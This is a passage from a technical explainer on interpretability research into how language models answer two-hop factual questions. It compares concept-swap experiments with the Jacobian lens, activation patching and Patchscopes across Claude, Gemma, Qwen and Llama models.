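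Prompt pairs that differ only in the city are a weak test, because the model would also answer Sacramento if V held the city's identity or the finished answer. For other pairs, the predicted answer depends on which of these V holds. In the table, the base prompt is the one that receives the patch.

| What V holds | Base: capital of Dallas's state. Source: largest city in Oakland's state | Base: county containing Dallas. Source: county containing Oakland |
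|---|---|---|
| City | Sacramento | Alameda |
| State | Sacramento | Dallas |
| Answer | Los Angeles | Alameda |

Of the three, only a state variable predicts Sacramento in the first test and no change in the second.

V can also be part of a vector, found by training rather than identified in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues used for their MLP direction, learns a rotation of the vector after which a few coordinates play the role of s. The rotation is trained to make the patched model agree with the algorithm.

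### Maps that fit any algorithm

A rotation is a simple map between the model's vectors and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed the map to be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input and be able to lead to any output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

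This is possible because the map can perform the intermediate steps itself. If the vector identifies the whole prompt, a complex enough map can detect Dallas, look up Texas, replace it with California and output a vector that makes the remaining layers produce Sacramento, even if the network has no representation of states.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences like the one about John and Mary, using the Pythia models. With a complex non-linear map, they could fit an algorithm for the task to untrained models with random weights at 100 percent interchange accuracy. The same kind of map also gave near-perfect accuracy throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, which only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once that model was fully trained.

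These scores came from test data that the researchers had kept out of the map's training, so held-out data alone is not enough protection. An untrained copy of the model makes a useful comparison, because if the algorithm fits that copy equally well, the map is probably responsible for the fit. The map also has to be constrained, but restricting it to linear functions assumes that models encode the relevant concepts linearly. If a model encodes them another way, a linear test could fail even though the model uses them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

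A concept swap is usually more constrained than a trained map because its directions can come from other prompts, without being trained to make the model output "Sacramento".

### How the variable leads to the answer

If V passes these tests with a linear map and new prompts, it holds a variable that controls the answer, because setting that variable to California makes the model respond as if the city were in California. But an interchange test compares only final outputs, so it doesn't show how the model computes the answer from V.

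No two U.S. states have capitals with the same name, so knowing the capital is as good as knowing the state. Consider an algorithm that finds the capital first and then copies it:

s = capital(state(city))

answer = s

If every prompt asks for a capital, this algorithm and the one that finds the state first make the same prediction for every interchange, so even perfect accuracy couldn't show whether the model computes Austin before or after V.

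Changing the question in the source prompt, as in the table above, would rule out a V that holds only the finished answer. It wouldn't rule out the bundle version of the carried-answer account, because a bundle of facts about the state changes whenever the state does. To distinguish that version from a transformation, an experimenter has to change the state without changing its stored attributes, or find out whether later components read the state or the attributes.

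## Does replacing the intermediate concept change the answer?

Replacing the intermediate concept often changes the answer in large models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports swapping the intermediate concept in three Claude models. In each model, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept for more than half of 50 two-hop questions.

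Whether this supports the transformation account depends on whether the swap also brings in other information, such as the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues take their directions from the J-lens rather than from averaged vectors or learned features, and they ran two experiments relevant to whether those directions contain the answer. Researchers who repeated parts of the work on open models got weaker and less specific results.

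### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a vector from a middle layer as if it were already in the encoding that the last layer uses. The J-lens translates the vector first. The translation comes from asking how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would affect the final vectors, both at the same token and at later ones. For one prompt and one pair of tokens, the answer is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each entry of the final vector per unit of change in each entry of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices:

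J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over every token t, every token t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. The lens then applies the model's own output layer to the translated vector:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. Each row of W_U · J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one word. Adding the vector for "spider" to the hidden state h makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at the current position or a later one.

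Averaging the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts separates a concept from its use in a particular prompt. If a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, strengthening the spider concept raises the score of "8", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would mix spider into the direction for "8". Few of the prompts ask about legs, so this link mostly averages out.

J-lens vectors should also be less prone to contamination than averaged vectors. An average over texts about Texas includes everything the model adds whenever it represents Texas, while the J-lens vector for "Texas" includes only what makes the model more likely to write "Texas". In the toy carried-answer vector T + 0.6A, if only T has that effect, the J-lens vector is T alone.

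This isn't guaranteed, though. "Austin, Texas" is a common phrase, so a representation of Austin may make the model more likely to write "Texas" two tokens later. Because the average includes effects on later tokens, the vector for "Texas" could include part of the Austin representation.

### Swapping two coordinates

To swap a source concept s for a target concept t, Gurnee and colleagues find the coordinates c_s and c_t that bring c_s·v_s + c_t·v_t as close as possible to h, where v_s and v_t are the two J-lens vectors. They then exchange the coordinates, which amounts to

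h(new) = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

Everything in h that is perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0, 5). The dot product of h with v_t is 1.2, which wrongly suggests that the target concept is present. The coordinates are 2 and 0, and the swap gives

(2, 0, 5) + 2 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 5)

which is 2·v_t plus the untouched third entry. The calculation corrects for overlap between the two concepts being swapped, but not for overlap between a concept and the answer.

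A swap can't work if both concepts have small coordinates in h, because c_s − c_t is then close to zero and the vector barely changes. A double-strength swap doubles the change, which in this example would leave coordinates of −2 and 4.

The edit acts on the residual stream, and the directions it uses are not trained to produce the new answer. Both facts make it less likely that the swap works only by activating a dormant pathway.

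### From eight legs to six

One of the prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens gives "spider" as a top word, although neither the prompt nor the output contains it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" at every token, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". The prompt was unchanged, so the new answer must have come from the edit.

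The systematic test used 50 two-hop factual prompts and replaced each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category, such as one animal with another. A trial counted as a success only if the replacement's answer became the model's most likely output. The swap succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, the gap between Haiku and the larger models could be partly due to chance.

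These rates are hard to explain if the intermediate concept plays no causal part, because the prompt's starting entity stays the same. But they don't measure how much the models rely on the concept. A swap can fail because a second route keeps the old answer ranked first, or because the J-lens direction for the concept is poor. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can't directly represent a concept that takes several.

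A successful swap also doesn't always indicate a transformation. In another example, a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of "small". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". The model had already found the answer and only had to express it in Chinese, so it was re-encoding the answer rather than recalling another fact.

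### Which swap works first?

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" vector also contains some "8". In Sonnet 4.5, they compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers, over different ranges of layers. If the spider swap worked only because the vector contained some "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. If this is a share of the model's depth, which is how the paper numbers its layers, that is about four of the 25 evenly spaced layers the paper samples. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents and uses the intermediate concept before it computes the answer.

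The test does count against an answer hidden in the form that the J-lens reads. But an answer stored early in some other form would pass it. Suppose the early layers encode Austin along a direction E, and an attention head later converts E into A, the direction that the lens recognises. Suppose also that the J-lens vector for Texas is slightly contaminated, so that it equals T + eE, and that the vector for California contains Sacramento's early encoding in the same way. Now compare the two swaps at an early layer:

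- Swapping Texas for California also replaces some of Austin's early encoding with Sacramento's, so it can change the answer.
- Swapping A for Sacramento's direction does nothing, because neither is present yet.

Swapping the answer starts to work only after the conversion, so swapping the intermediate concept takes effect first, even though the answer was present in the model all along.

There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. Geva and colleagues found that the answer usually ranked low when they applied the output layer to the entity's vector, so a stored answer would have to be in another encoding. The J-lens corrects for changes of encoding that happen in most contexts, but a head that extracts a capital only when the prompt requires one would have little effect on most of the 1,000 prompts. The average over those prompts could therefore miss facts that the model extracts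 only when it needs them to answer a question.

Another weakness of the spider example is that both answers, "8" and "6", are small integers. In a different experiment, swaps of number words worked poorly, and the paper suggests that the model's working representation of small integers may not align with their J-lens vectors. If the lens has poor directions for "8" and "6", the answer swap could start late for that reason alone.

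### A shared direction for France and Paris

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the athlete study, considers another explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. His example is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might get a general "Frenchness" from champagne and "is a capital city" from the question, then add the two to reach Paris without ever using France as an input.

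We can write this with four perpendicular unit vectors: F for being French, Z for being Chinese, N for being a country and K for being a capital city.

France = F + N, Paris = F + K

China = Z + N, Beijing = Z + K

The prompt produces F + K, which is Paris. Applying the swap formula to France and China gives coordinates of 2/3 and −1/3, which differ by 1, so

F + K + (Z + N) − (F + N) = Z + K

The answer becomes Beijing, although the model never looked up a capital. Swapping Paris for Beijing directly also gives Z + K. Under this explanation, the two swaps should work about equally well at any given layer.

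That prediction fails for Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the intermediate worked better than swapping the answer in the middle layers, so Nanda thinks the explanation is unlikely for Claude. But when he and two colleagues repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate had only a weak effect, and swapping the answer was strictly better. On some of the prompts he examined, the two swaps worked about equally well.

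In his review, Nanda attributes this to the test questions. The facts that Qwen could combine may have been too easy, with many pairs like France and Paris whose representations are related by simple addition. If he is right, questions about capitals, including the Dallas question, are a poor choice for this kind of test. The spider question is better because it is hard to see what general quality a spider would share with the number eight. Another possible explanation is that Qwen uses the intermediate concept less than Claude does.

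### What the lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues also tested probes, which are directions they built without the J-lens, using the averages over varied prompts described earlier. They approximated each probe with a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. They then swapped this combination and the remainder separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

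| What the swap exchanged | Trials in which the new answer came out on top |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vector for the concept's name | 60% |
| The part of the probe made of J-lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

Although the remainder makes up most of the probe, it had less than half the effect. In the last row, the researchers also stopped later layers from using the inserted remainder to change the lens coordinates. The effect almost disappeared, which suggests the remainder works mainly by making the model represent the new concept in the form that the lens reads.

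This is better evidence about a hidden answer than the comparison of layers. Suppose the model adds a bundle of stored facts whenever it represents France or China. The probes would then contain those facts too, and if the J-lens can't read them, they would be in the remainder. Swapping the remainder should replace Paris with Beijing, even if the lens coordinates stay at France. This didn't happen in most trials, so a hidden bundle that later layers read directly doesn't seem to explain the successful swaps.

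The experiment has two gaps. First, the model could retrieve an answer early because the prompt asks for it. Such an answer would mostly cancel out of the probe, whose prompts ask different questions, but could still be present in the actual two-hop prompt. Second, the researchers held fixed the coordinates of the concept's name and of the 25 words in its J-lens part. If "Paris" or "Beijing" was among those words, this could have kept a stored answer from reaching the output. The 6 percent figure would then understate how often the remainder contains a usable answer, though 28 percent would still be a rough upper limit.

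### One swap under many questions

If later layers take the intermediate concept as their input, one swap should change the answers to many questions. The swap of France for China described earlier changed the answers for capital, language and continent. Swaps succeeded in 40 percent of all 192 trials (four categories, each with twelve ordered pairs of concepts and four questions), or 53 percent at double strength.

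Gurnee and colleagues found that most failed swaps involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens beforehand. This is expected, because the swap formula can only exchange coordinates that are already there. Countries had the strongest presence and gave the most reliable swaps, while number words had the weakest presence.

These results rule out a single stored answer, but not a group of answers stored together, because four facts about each country are few enough to store that way. Questions whose answers depend on the rest of the prompt are a better test.

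One of the paper's prompts comes close to this. It shows a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and tells the model that the last outcome made it happy or sad. The model has to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens shows words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two changed the answer from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad one.

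"Repeat" leads to A only because of the earlier choice in this example. The J-lens vector for "repeat" is an average over unrelated texts, so it should not contain A. Later layers must have combined the concept with the earlier choice. Nanda finds this example especially compelling and has no good alternative explanation. But the model takes A and B from the prompt, so the example shows that models can compute with a concept in this form but doesn't show that they retrieve facts from their weights this way.

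Another experiment does involve stored facts. The model read a passage in Spanish that never named its language, followed by a question. Swapping the concept "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens changed the model's answers: the famous author went from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and the currency before the euro went from the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages, answers to questions like these matched the new language in essentially every trial. A bundle of facts about each language could still explain this, but the bundle would have to be large.

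In one of the paper's tests, the model had to give the first letter of the number of characters in a line, spelled out as a word. The model had read lines of 46 characters and answered "F", for forty-six. After a swap that replaced every count in the forties with the matching one in the sixties, it answered "S". It seems more likely that a model works out the letter when asked than that it stores the letter whenever it represents the number.

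None of this shows which components perform the computation. Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and he places the J-lens firmly in the first group.

### Why one-fact questions also respond

Surprisingly, the swap works on a prompt such as "The capital of France is". In his review, Nanda explains single-fact recall much as the athlete study did. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up facts about Jordan at his name, including basketball and Chicago, before it has access to the words "plays the sport of".

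If countries work the same way, the vector at "France" should contain Paris before the middle layers, where Gurnee and colleagues make their swaps. Replacing only France should then leave Paris in place, but country swaps changed the answer more reliably than any others. Either the vector for "China" also contains some information about Beijing, or the later layers look up the capital again from the country, and the result doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

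The paper's ablation experiments also appear to conflict with this. At each token, over a band of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words among the model's ten most likely outputs. Even the heaviest version barely affected accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but it reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero. The paper lists one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks that don't need these directions.

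That label fits only some recall tasks. MMLU lists the possible answers, so the model only has to recognise the right one. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below the normal score of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A model's answer can stay the same when the lens coordinate is ablated and still change when it is swapped. Suppose the coordinate for France adds 4 to Paris's score and another route adds 3. Removing the coordinate leaves Paris with 3, which may still be the highest score. Swapping it for China gives Beijing 4 against 3 for Paris, so the answer changes. The model can therefore do without the lens direction, even though a swap along that direction can override everything else.

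The collapse on two-hop questions is better evidence that models need these directions. The ablation spares likely outputs, so it should leave "Austin" intact at the last token if it is already in lens-readable form there. The model still failed, so it apparently needed other concepts in those layers. However, the ablation may not spare an "Austin" stored at the "Dallas" token, where the most likely next word is "is". It could have removed the answer there along with Texas.

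### Replications on open models

*JLence*, an informal reproduction on GitHub, tested the swap from France to China on smaller open models. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the top answers changed from Paris to Beijing, from French to Mandarin, from Europe to Asia and from the euro to the renminbi. Qwen2.5-1.5B also gave the answers for China to all four questions.

As a control, the reproduction applied the same swap to a question about the capital of Germany, where the answer should stay Berlin. In Qwen2.5-7B, Beijing's probability stayed at about 0.5 percent. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Berlin fell from 48 percent to 0.8 percent, and in Gemma, where Berlin had started at 58 percent, Beijing rose to 72 percent. In those two models, the edit seems to replace any European country with China, or to add China so strongly that the original country hardly matters. Their changed answers to the original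 question therefore provide little evidence about how they use France in particular.

*JLence* also tried a two-hop prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens ranked France first at layer 6 and had Paris among its top few words from layer 7. In Gemma-2-9B, it ranked Paris first at layer 25 of 42, with France close behind until layer 40. *JLence* interprets this as two hops, from the tower to France and then to Paris. But the tower is in Paris, so the model could get the answer without France, and a landmark outside the capital would have been a better choice.

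In Claude, the language swap from Spanish to French changed answers to questions about the passage, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In the models that *JLence* tested, the continuation also became French. The reproduction attributes the difference to scale, since its models are much smaller than Claude. In these smaller models, the swap seems to affect far more than the single variable it is meant to change.

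In his review, Nanda reports that he could read intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts on Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduce the effects of swapping them. He could not reproduce the results on planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic, and thinks this could be due to mistakes in the setup or to Qwen being a weaker model. He still finds the evidence for a shared space of intermediate variables persuasive, and regards the J-lens as a noisy approximation to it. He expects the noise to matter more for interventions than for reading, because an edit that misses part of a concept also adds any error in the direction.

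The J-lens's poor next-word predictions on GPT-2 are weaker evidence against it than they seem. In an informal test on the small and medium versions, the logit lens predicted the model's next word better at nearly every layer. Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness in their own models, where the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting the next word. They argue that a lens that predicts the output well tends to miss the intermediate concepts. In their tests, the J-lens found more of those concepts than the logit lens did, and swaps along its directions changed the answer more often.

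In the GPT-2 test, the J-lens was also worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead. The method's rationale doesn't explain this result, because the J-lens's average includes effects on later words. The result suggests that the directions may be poor in very small models. The test doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses intermediate concepts, because it included no two-hop questions or swaps.

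## At which token and layer is the intermediate concept used?

Gurnee and colleagues swapped the intermediate concept at every token of the spider prompt, so the result doesn't show which token's copy the model uses. Zahedi and colleagues edited the vector of one token at one layer at a time in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. In the Dallas question, they could read Texas at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at "is". Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" changed the answer to Sacramento, but the same edit at "is" did not. They conclude that Gemma computes the capital from the Texas at "Dallas" and doesn't use the copy at "is". Their evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second.

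### Where the state is readable

The test used the 25 U.S. questions and 30 world questions that Gemma answered correctly. At the city's token, the J-lens ranked the right U.S. state among its top five words from layer 7 (the median over questions), 15 layers earlier than the logit lens did. For the world questions, the right country appeared at layer 15. A wrong state used as a control, such as California for Dallas, never entered the top five at that token.

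At the last token, the J-lens read the state from layer 23 and its capital from layer 27. The state appeared before the capital in 92 percent of the U.S. questions. For Dallas, "Austin" entered the top five at layer 26 but didn't become the top word until layer 31.

### Swapping the state in one vector

To replace an old concept with a new one, Zahedi and colleagues compute

h(new) = h − (h·d_old)d_old + s·|h·d_old|·d_new

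Here h is the vector at one token and layer, d_old and d_new are unit-length directions for the two words, and s is the strength of the swap. The second term removes the old concept, and the third adds s times as much of the new one. Unlike the coordinate exchange that Gurnee and colleagues use, this formula doesn't correct for overlap between the two directions. For example, let d_old = (1, 0, 0), d_new = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0, 5). With s = 4, the swap gives

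(0, 0, 5) + 8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.8, 6.4, 5)

The dot product with the new direction rises from 1.2 to 8, but the dot product with the old direction also rises, from 2 to 4.8. A strong swap from Texas to California may therefore also add a lot of what the two have in common, such as being a U.S. state.

The table shows how often each edit at strength 4 made the model answer with the new place's capital. Swaps at the city's token worked best at layer 21 for the U.S. questions and at layer 18 for the world questions.

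| Edit | U.S. | World |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city's token, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city (Dallas for Oakland) at its own token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The 92 percent figure comes from 40 pairs of cities, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 82 to 100. Random edits never produced the new capital. Pasting in the whole vector from the other city's prompt worked about as often as swapping the state, so the swap changed nearly everything in the vector that mattered for the answer.

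Swapping the state was more effective than swapping the city, which is evidence against a pure shortcut from the city's identity to the capital. If Gemma had worked out Austin by layer 20 and stored it separately at "Dallas", replacing Texas at layer 21 should have left Austin in place. It did not, so either the second hop was still incomplete at layer 21, or the direction for California also contained some Sacramento, and in a strong swap even a little would be enough to change the answer.

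### The same edit with one-fact prompts

Zahedi and colleagues also tested swaps on one-step tasks. Each prompt gave five solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, and then a new item to complete. They used a strength of 2. They compared the J-lens swap with a random edit of the same size and with copying the item's whole vector from another prompt.

| Task | J-lens swap | Random edit | Whole vector copied |
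|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to its opposite | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English word to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

These rates are for the best layer in each task, which was layer 20 for capitals and layer 21 for companies. Picking the best layer on half of the pairs and scoring it on the other half changed the rates by at most 5 percentage points.

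The swaps for the two factual tasks moved the vector by only 1 to 5 percent of its length, so they didn't work by overwhelming the other information in it. When a swap failed, Gemma still gave its original answer. The edit may have been too weak in those cases, or the vector may have held a stored answer that the swap didn't change.

For opposites and translations, copying the vector worked but swapping didn't. So the vector contains the information Gemma needs, but not along the word's J-lens direction. The J-lens ranked countries first or second at their own tokens from layer 1, but ranked the words in these two tasks only about 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over many contexts preserves a word's effects only when they are consistent, as they usually are for names.

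### The handoff layer

Zahedi and colleagues copied single vectors from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt to find when the answer stops depending on the city's token.

| Vector copied | Layer 24 or below | Layer 25 or above |
|---|---|---|
| City's token | Sacramento | Austin |
| Last token | Austin | Sacramento |

Layer 25 is therefore the handoff layer. From there on, the answer depends on the last token's vector instead of the city's. In the country-to-capital task, the handoff came slightly earlier. Pasting Japan's vector over Russia's changed the answer from Moscow to Tokyo at layers up to 21, but the answer stayed Moscow from layer 22 on.

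*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) found the same reversal in four other models with one-step prompts about capitals, past tenses, plurals and other relations. In the early and middle layers, copying the entity's vector transferred the new answer 90 to 100 percent of the time, while copying the last token's vector did so about 2 percent of the time. In the late layers, the rates were 2 to 4 percent for the entity's vector and 88 to 97 percent for the last token's. The depth of the switch differed between models. It came at around layer 18 to 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B but at layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B.

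Agarwal found, as did Geva and colleagues, that the last token represents the request before it receives the entity. For instance, Agarwal copied the last token's vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. Copies like this in the middle layers usually produced the requested language for the original country, here "French". They did so in 79 to 86 percent of cases at each model's best layer, while the other prompt's own answer, such as "Japanese", appeared in at most 11 percent. This order fits both the transformation and the carried-answer accounts, because the request could guide a computation or select a stored answer.

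The top answer can switch abruptly even when the information moves gradually over several layers. Suppose the attention heads in each of layers 22 to 27 move one unit of evidence from "Dallas" to "is". If we paste the Oakland vector over "Dallas" after layer 23, "is" receives two units for Austin and four for Sacramento, so Sacramento leads. If we paste it after layer 25, Austin leads by four to two. The transfer seems to happen around layer 24 or 25, although it takes six layers.

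Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured the layer at which the transfer ends by blocking later tokens from attending to the token that represents the intermediate concept. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking this attention from layer 22 onwards preserved 86 percent of the correct two-hop answers, and blocking it from layer 24 onwards preserved 99 percent. The equivalent end points were layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 26 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. When Shi blocked this attention from the early layers onwards, the models still gave more than half of their correct answers. Some of the information may have reached the last token through other tokens, or the models may not always have needed the intermediate concept.

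### Does Gemma use the Texas at "is"?

For the Dallas question, the last token's vector controls the answer from layer 25, but the J-lens can't read Austin there until layer 26. The median gap for U.S. questions is about two layers. By layer 25, the vector must hold something that leads to Austin, but the lens readings don't show what it is.

Zahedi and colleagues think Gemma computes the capital at "Dallas". If so, Austin must reach "is" in a form that the J-lens, which is an average over unrelated prompts, does not detect at first. Alternatively, an attention head could turn Texas into Austin while moving it, like the country-to-capital heads that Elhelo and Geva found in Pythia. Gemma would then use the representation of Texas at "Dallas" without ever representing Austin there.

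But Gemma could also move Texas to "is" and look up the capital there, using a part of the representation that the swap doesn't change. At the last token, the J-lens direction for "Texas" may mainly represent Texas as a possible next word, since Gemma's most common mistake on these questions is to answer with the state. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped Texas for California at "is", the model answered "California", as we would expect if the swap had changed a candidate answer. The vector could still have contained a separate representation of Texas as the state whose capital is needed. The strong swap may also have added so much of what states have in common that Gemma named a state instead of a capital.

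The word tasks give a reason to take this seriously. In those tasks, swapping failed but copying the whole vector worked, and Zahedi and colleagues inferred that the J-lens direction was wrong. The same happens at the last token of the Dallas prompt, "is", but there they infer that the model doesn't use the concept. The difference is that the J-lens ranks Texas highly at "is". That supports their inference only if the lens detects the same representation of Texas that a lookup would use.

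The vector at "is" might instead carry the identity of Dallas, its top J-lens word from layer 26 to 30, and later layers could then retrieve Austin directly from Dallas. This explanation fits poorly with the swaps at the city's token, which replaced only the state and still changed the answer in 92 percent of pairs.

If the California direction does not already encode Sacramento, these experiments show that at least part of the second hop happens between layer 21, where replacing the state still works, and about layer 27, where the capital becomes readable. Within that range, the lookup could happen at "Dallas", in the attention heads that move information to "is", or at "is" itself.

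### When the capital appears as early as the country

In 77 percent of the world questions, the J-lens could read the capital at the last token no later than the layer where it could read the country. Zahedi and colleagues note that a memorised link between the city and the capital would produce this pattern. However, replacing the country changed the answer in 98 percent of pairs, which shouldn't happen if the model relied on such a link.

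The readings may show only when the information reaches the last token. If Gemma finds the capital at the city's token, attention could bring the country and the capital to the last token together. This would explain the world questions without a shortcut. It would not explain the U.S. questions, where the capital becomes readable about four layers after the state, even though that delay looks more like two-step reasoning.

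Alternatively, the direction for a country may contain part of the direction for its capital, as in Neel Nanda's example of a "Frenchness" that France and Paris share. Both words would then appear in the lens's output at about the same time, and swapping the country could by itself bring in the new capital. The J-lens's success with world questions is therefore weaker evidence for transformation than the 98 percent figure suggests.

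### Running out of layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) argued that models perform the second hop at the last token and sometimes start it too late. They studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in six Llama and Pythia models. To reduce shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could answer without the song's name or without the words "the performer of".

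They read vectors with Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to generate the name of the entity that a vector represents. The table gives their results for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

| Entity and token | Decoded in | Average first layer |
|---|---|---|
| John Lennon at "Imagine" | 46% | 8.9 |
| John Lennon at "is" | 37% | 14.3 |
| Yoko Ono at "is" | 74% | 13.5 |

In all six models, the intermediate concept appeared at the starting entity's token at an earlier layer, on average, than the answer did at the last token. In three of them, including this one, the answer appeared at the last token slightly before the copy of the intermediate concept did. This comparison is rough because each average covers only the questions where decoding worked, but it fits the view of Zahedi and colleagues that the answer doesn't depend on that copy.

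Another result from Biran and colleagues favours a lookup at the last token. They applied the logit lens to each layer's output at that token, as Geva and colleagues did for single facts. On correctly answered questions, the model's answer was the top word more often for MLP layers than for attention layers in every model (68.5 versus 28.8 percent in Llama 2 13B). This doesn't establish that the MLPs retrieve the answer, because an MLP can also strengthen an answer that attention has already moved there.

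They then looked at questions that a model got wrong despite knowing both facts. If the first hop finishes late, the layers that remain may not store the second fact. To test this, they introduced back-patching, which saves a token's vector from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer when the model runs the same prompt again. For example, moving a vector from layer 20 back to layer 8 lets layers 9 to 20 process it again. For 32 to 66 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and token, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer.

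Those rates are for the best pair of layers, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs to try. With that many attempts, some successes may come from disturbing the model in a way that happens to produce the right answer. The timing also doesn't always match the explanation. In four of the six models, the intermediate concept appeared later on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

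Shi found more direct evidence that an intermediate concept can form too late in the network to be used. In a prompt about the head of state of someone's country, he replaced the vector that should represent the country with one from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". This raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26% in three models, but only when he made the replacement in roughly the first dozen layers. Accuracy was 22–34% when the prompt named the country.

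The neutral sentence contains no question, so its vector can't contain an answer that the model selected for this question. It could still contain facts about the country. Late insertions may fail because other tokens have already received the information they use, or because the new vector erases information about the question that was stored at the token. The second explanation would fit the Gemma results, where both edits that worked in the middle layers kept the question intact. The swap changed only the state, and the copied vector came from a prompt with the same question.

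Some models avoid running out of layers by using the same layers repeatedly. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested one such model on chains of ten facts. It replaced the part of one token's vector that identifies an intermediate entity with the same part from a chain with a different starting point. After one more pass through the layers, the entities further along the chain had changed to match. The model almost never gave the new chain's final answer before the fifth pass, but then did so in 77 to 98 percent of cases. Changing an early entity therefore affects later steps in this model, although the same may not hold for a model that runs each layer once.

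### Answers that appear before the intermediate concept

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that models resolve each hop in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on two-, three- and four-hop questions that the models answered correctly. They define layer-order inversion as the final answer becoming decodable at a lower layer than an intermediate concept that should lead to it.

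| Hops, Llama 3 8B | First intermediate at the starting entity's token | Answer at the last token | Answer strictly first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layer 4.61 | Layer 10.11 | 37% |
| 3 | Layer 4.08 | Layer 4.64 | 46% |
| 4 | Layer 5.61 | Layer 4.24 | 70% |

The last column compares the two layers question by question, using only questions where both entities could be decoded. With two hops, the usual order holds on average but fails for more than a third of these questions. GPT-J's averages show no inversion relative to the first intermediate for any number of hops.

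Part of the inversion could be noise, because Patchscopes tends to produce common names when it reads early layers. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the 90 percent of outputs least similar to the original question. In the four-hop questions, the answer had appeared 1.4 layers before the first intermediate. That gap shrank to 0.2 layers when they filtered across the whole dataset, and to 0.8 layers when they filtered within each question. The inversion remained in both cases, but its size depends heavily on how they remove the noise.

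An early answer may also be a guess from the wording of the question. If the answer is a language, a common one such as English might be decodable at the last token even before the model has identified the country. This is less of a problem for the U.S. questions in Gemma, where Zahedi and colleagues found that at any layer, the J-lens's top five at the last token included the state of another city in at most 16 percent of questions.

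Liu and colleagues tested whether such early signals matter by adding noise to the starting entity and pasting single activations from that run into a normal one. In GPT-J, damaging early activations at the last few tokens lowered the answer's probability more than damaging those at the starting entity, especially with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less, so the early signal seems to contribute more in the weaker model. Liu and colleagues propose that models recall a broad set of likely answers in the early layers and select among them later. On this view, back-patching works by strengthening early recall of the answer rather than by giving the second hop more layers to run in.

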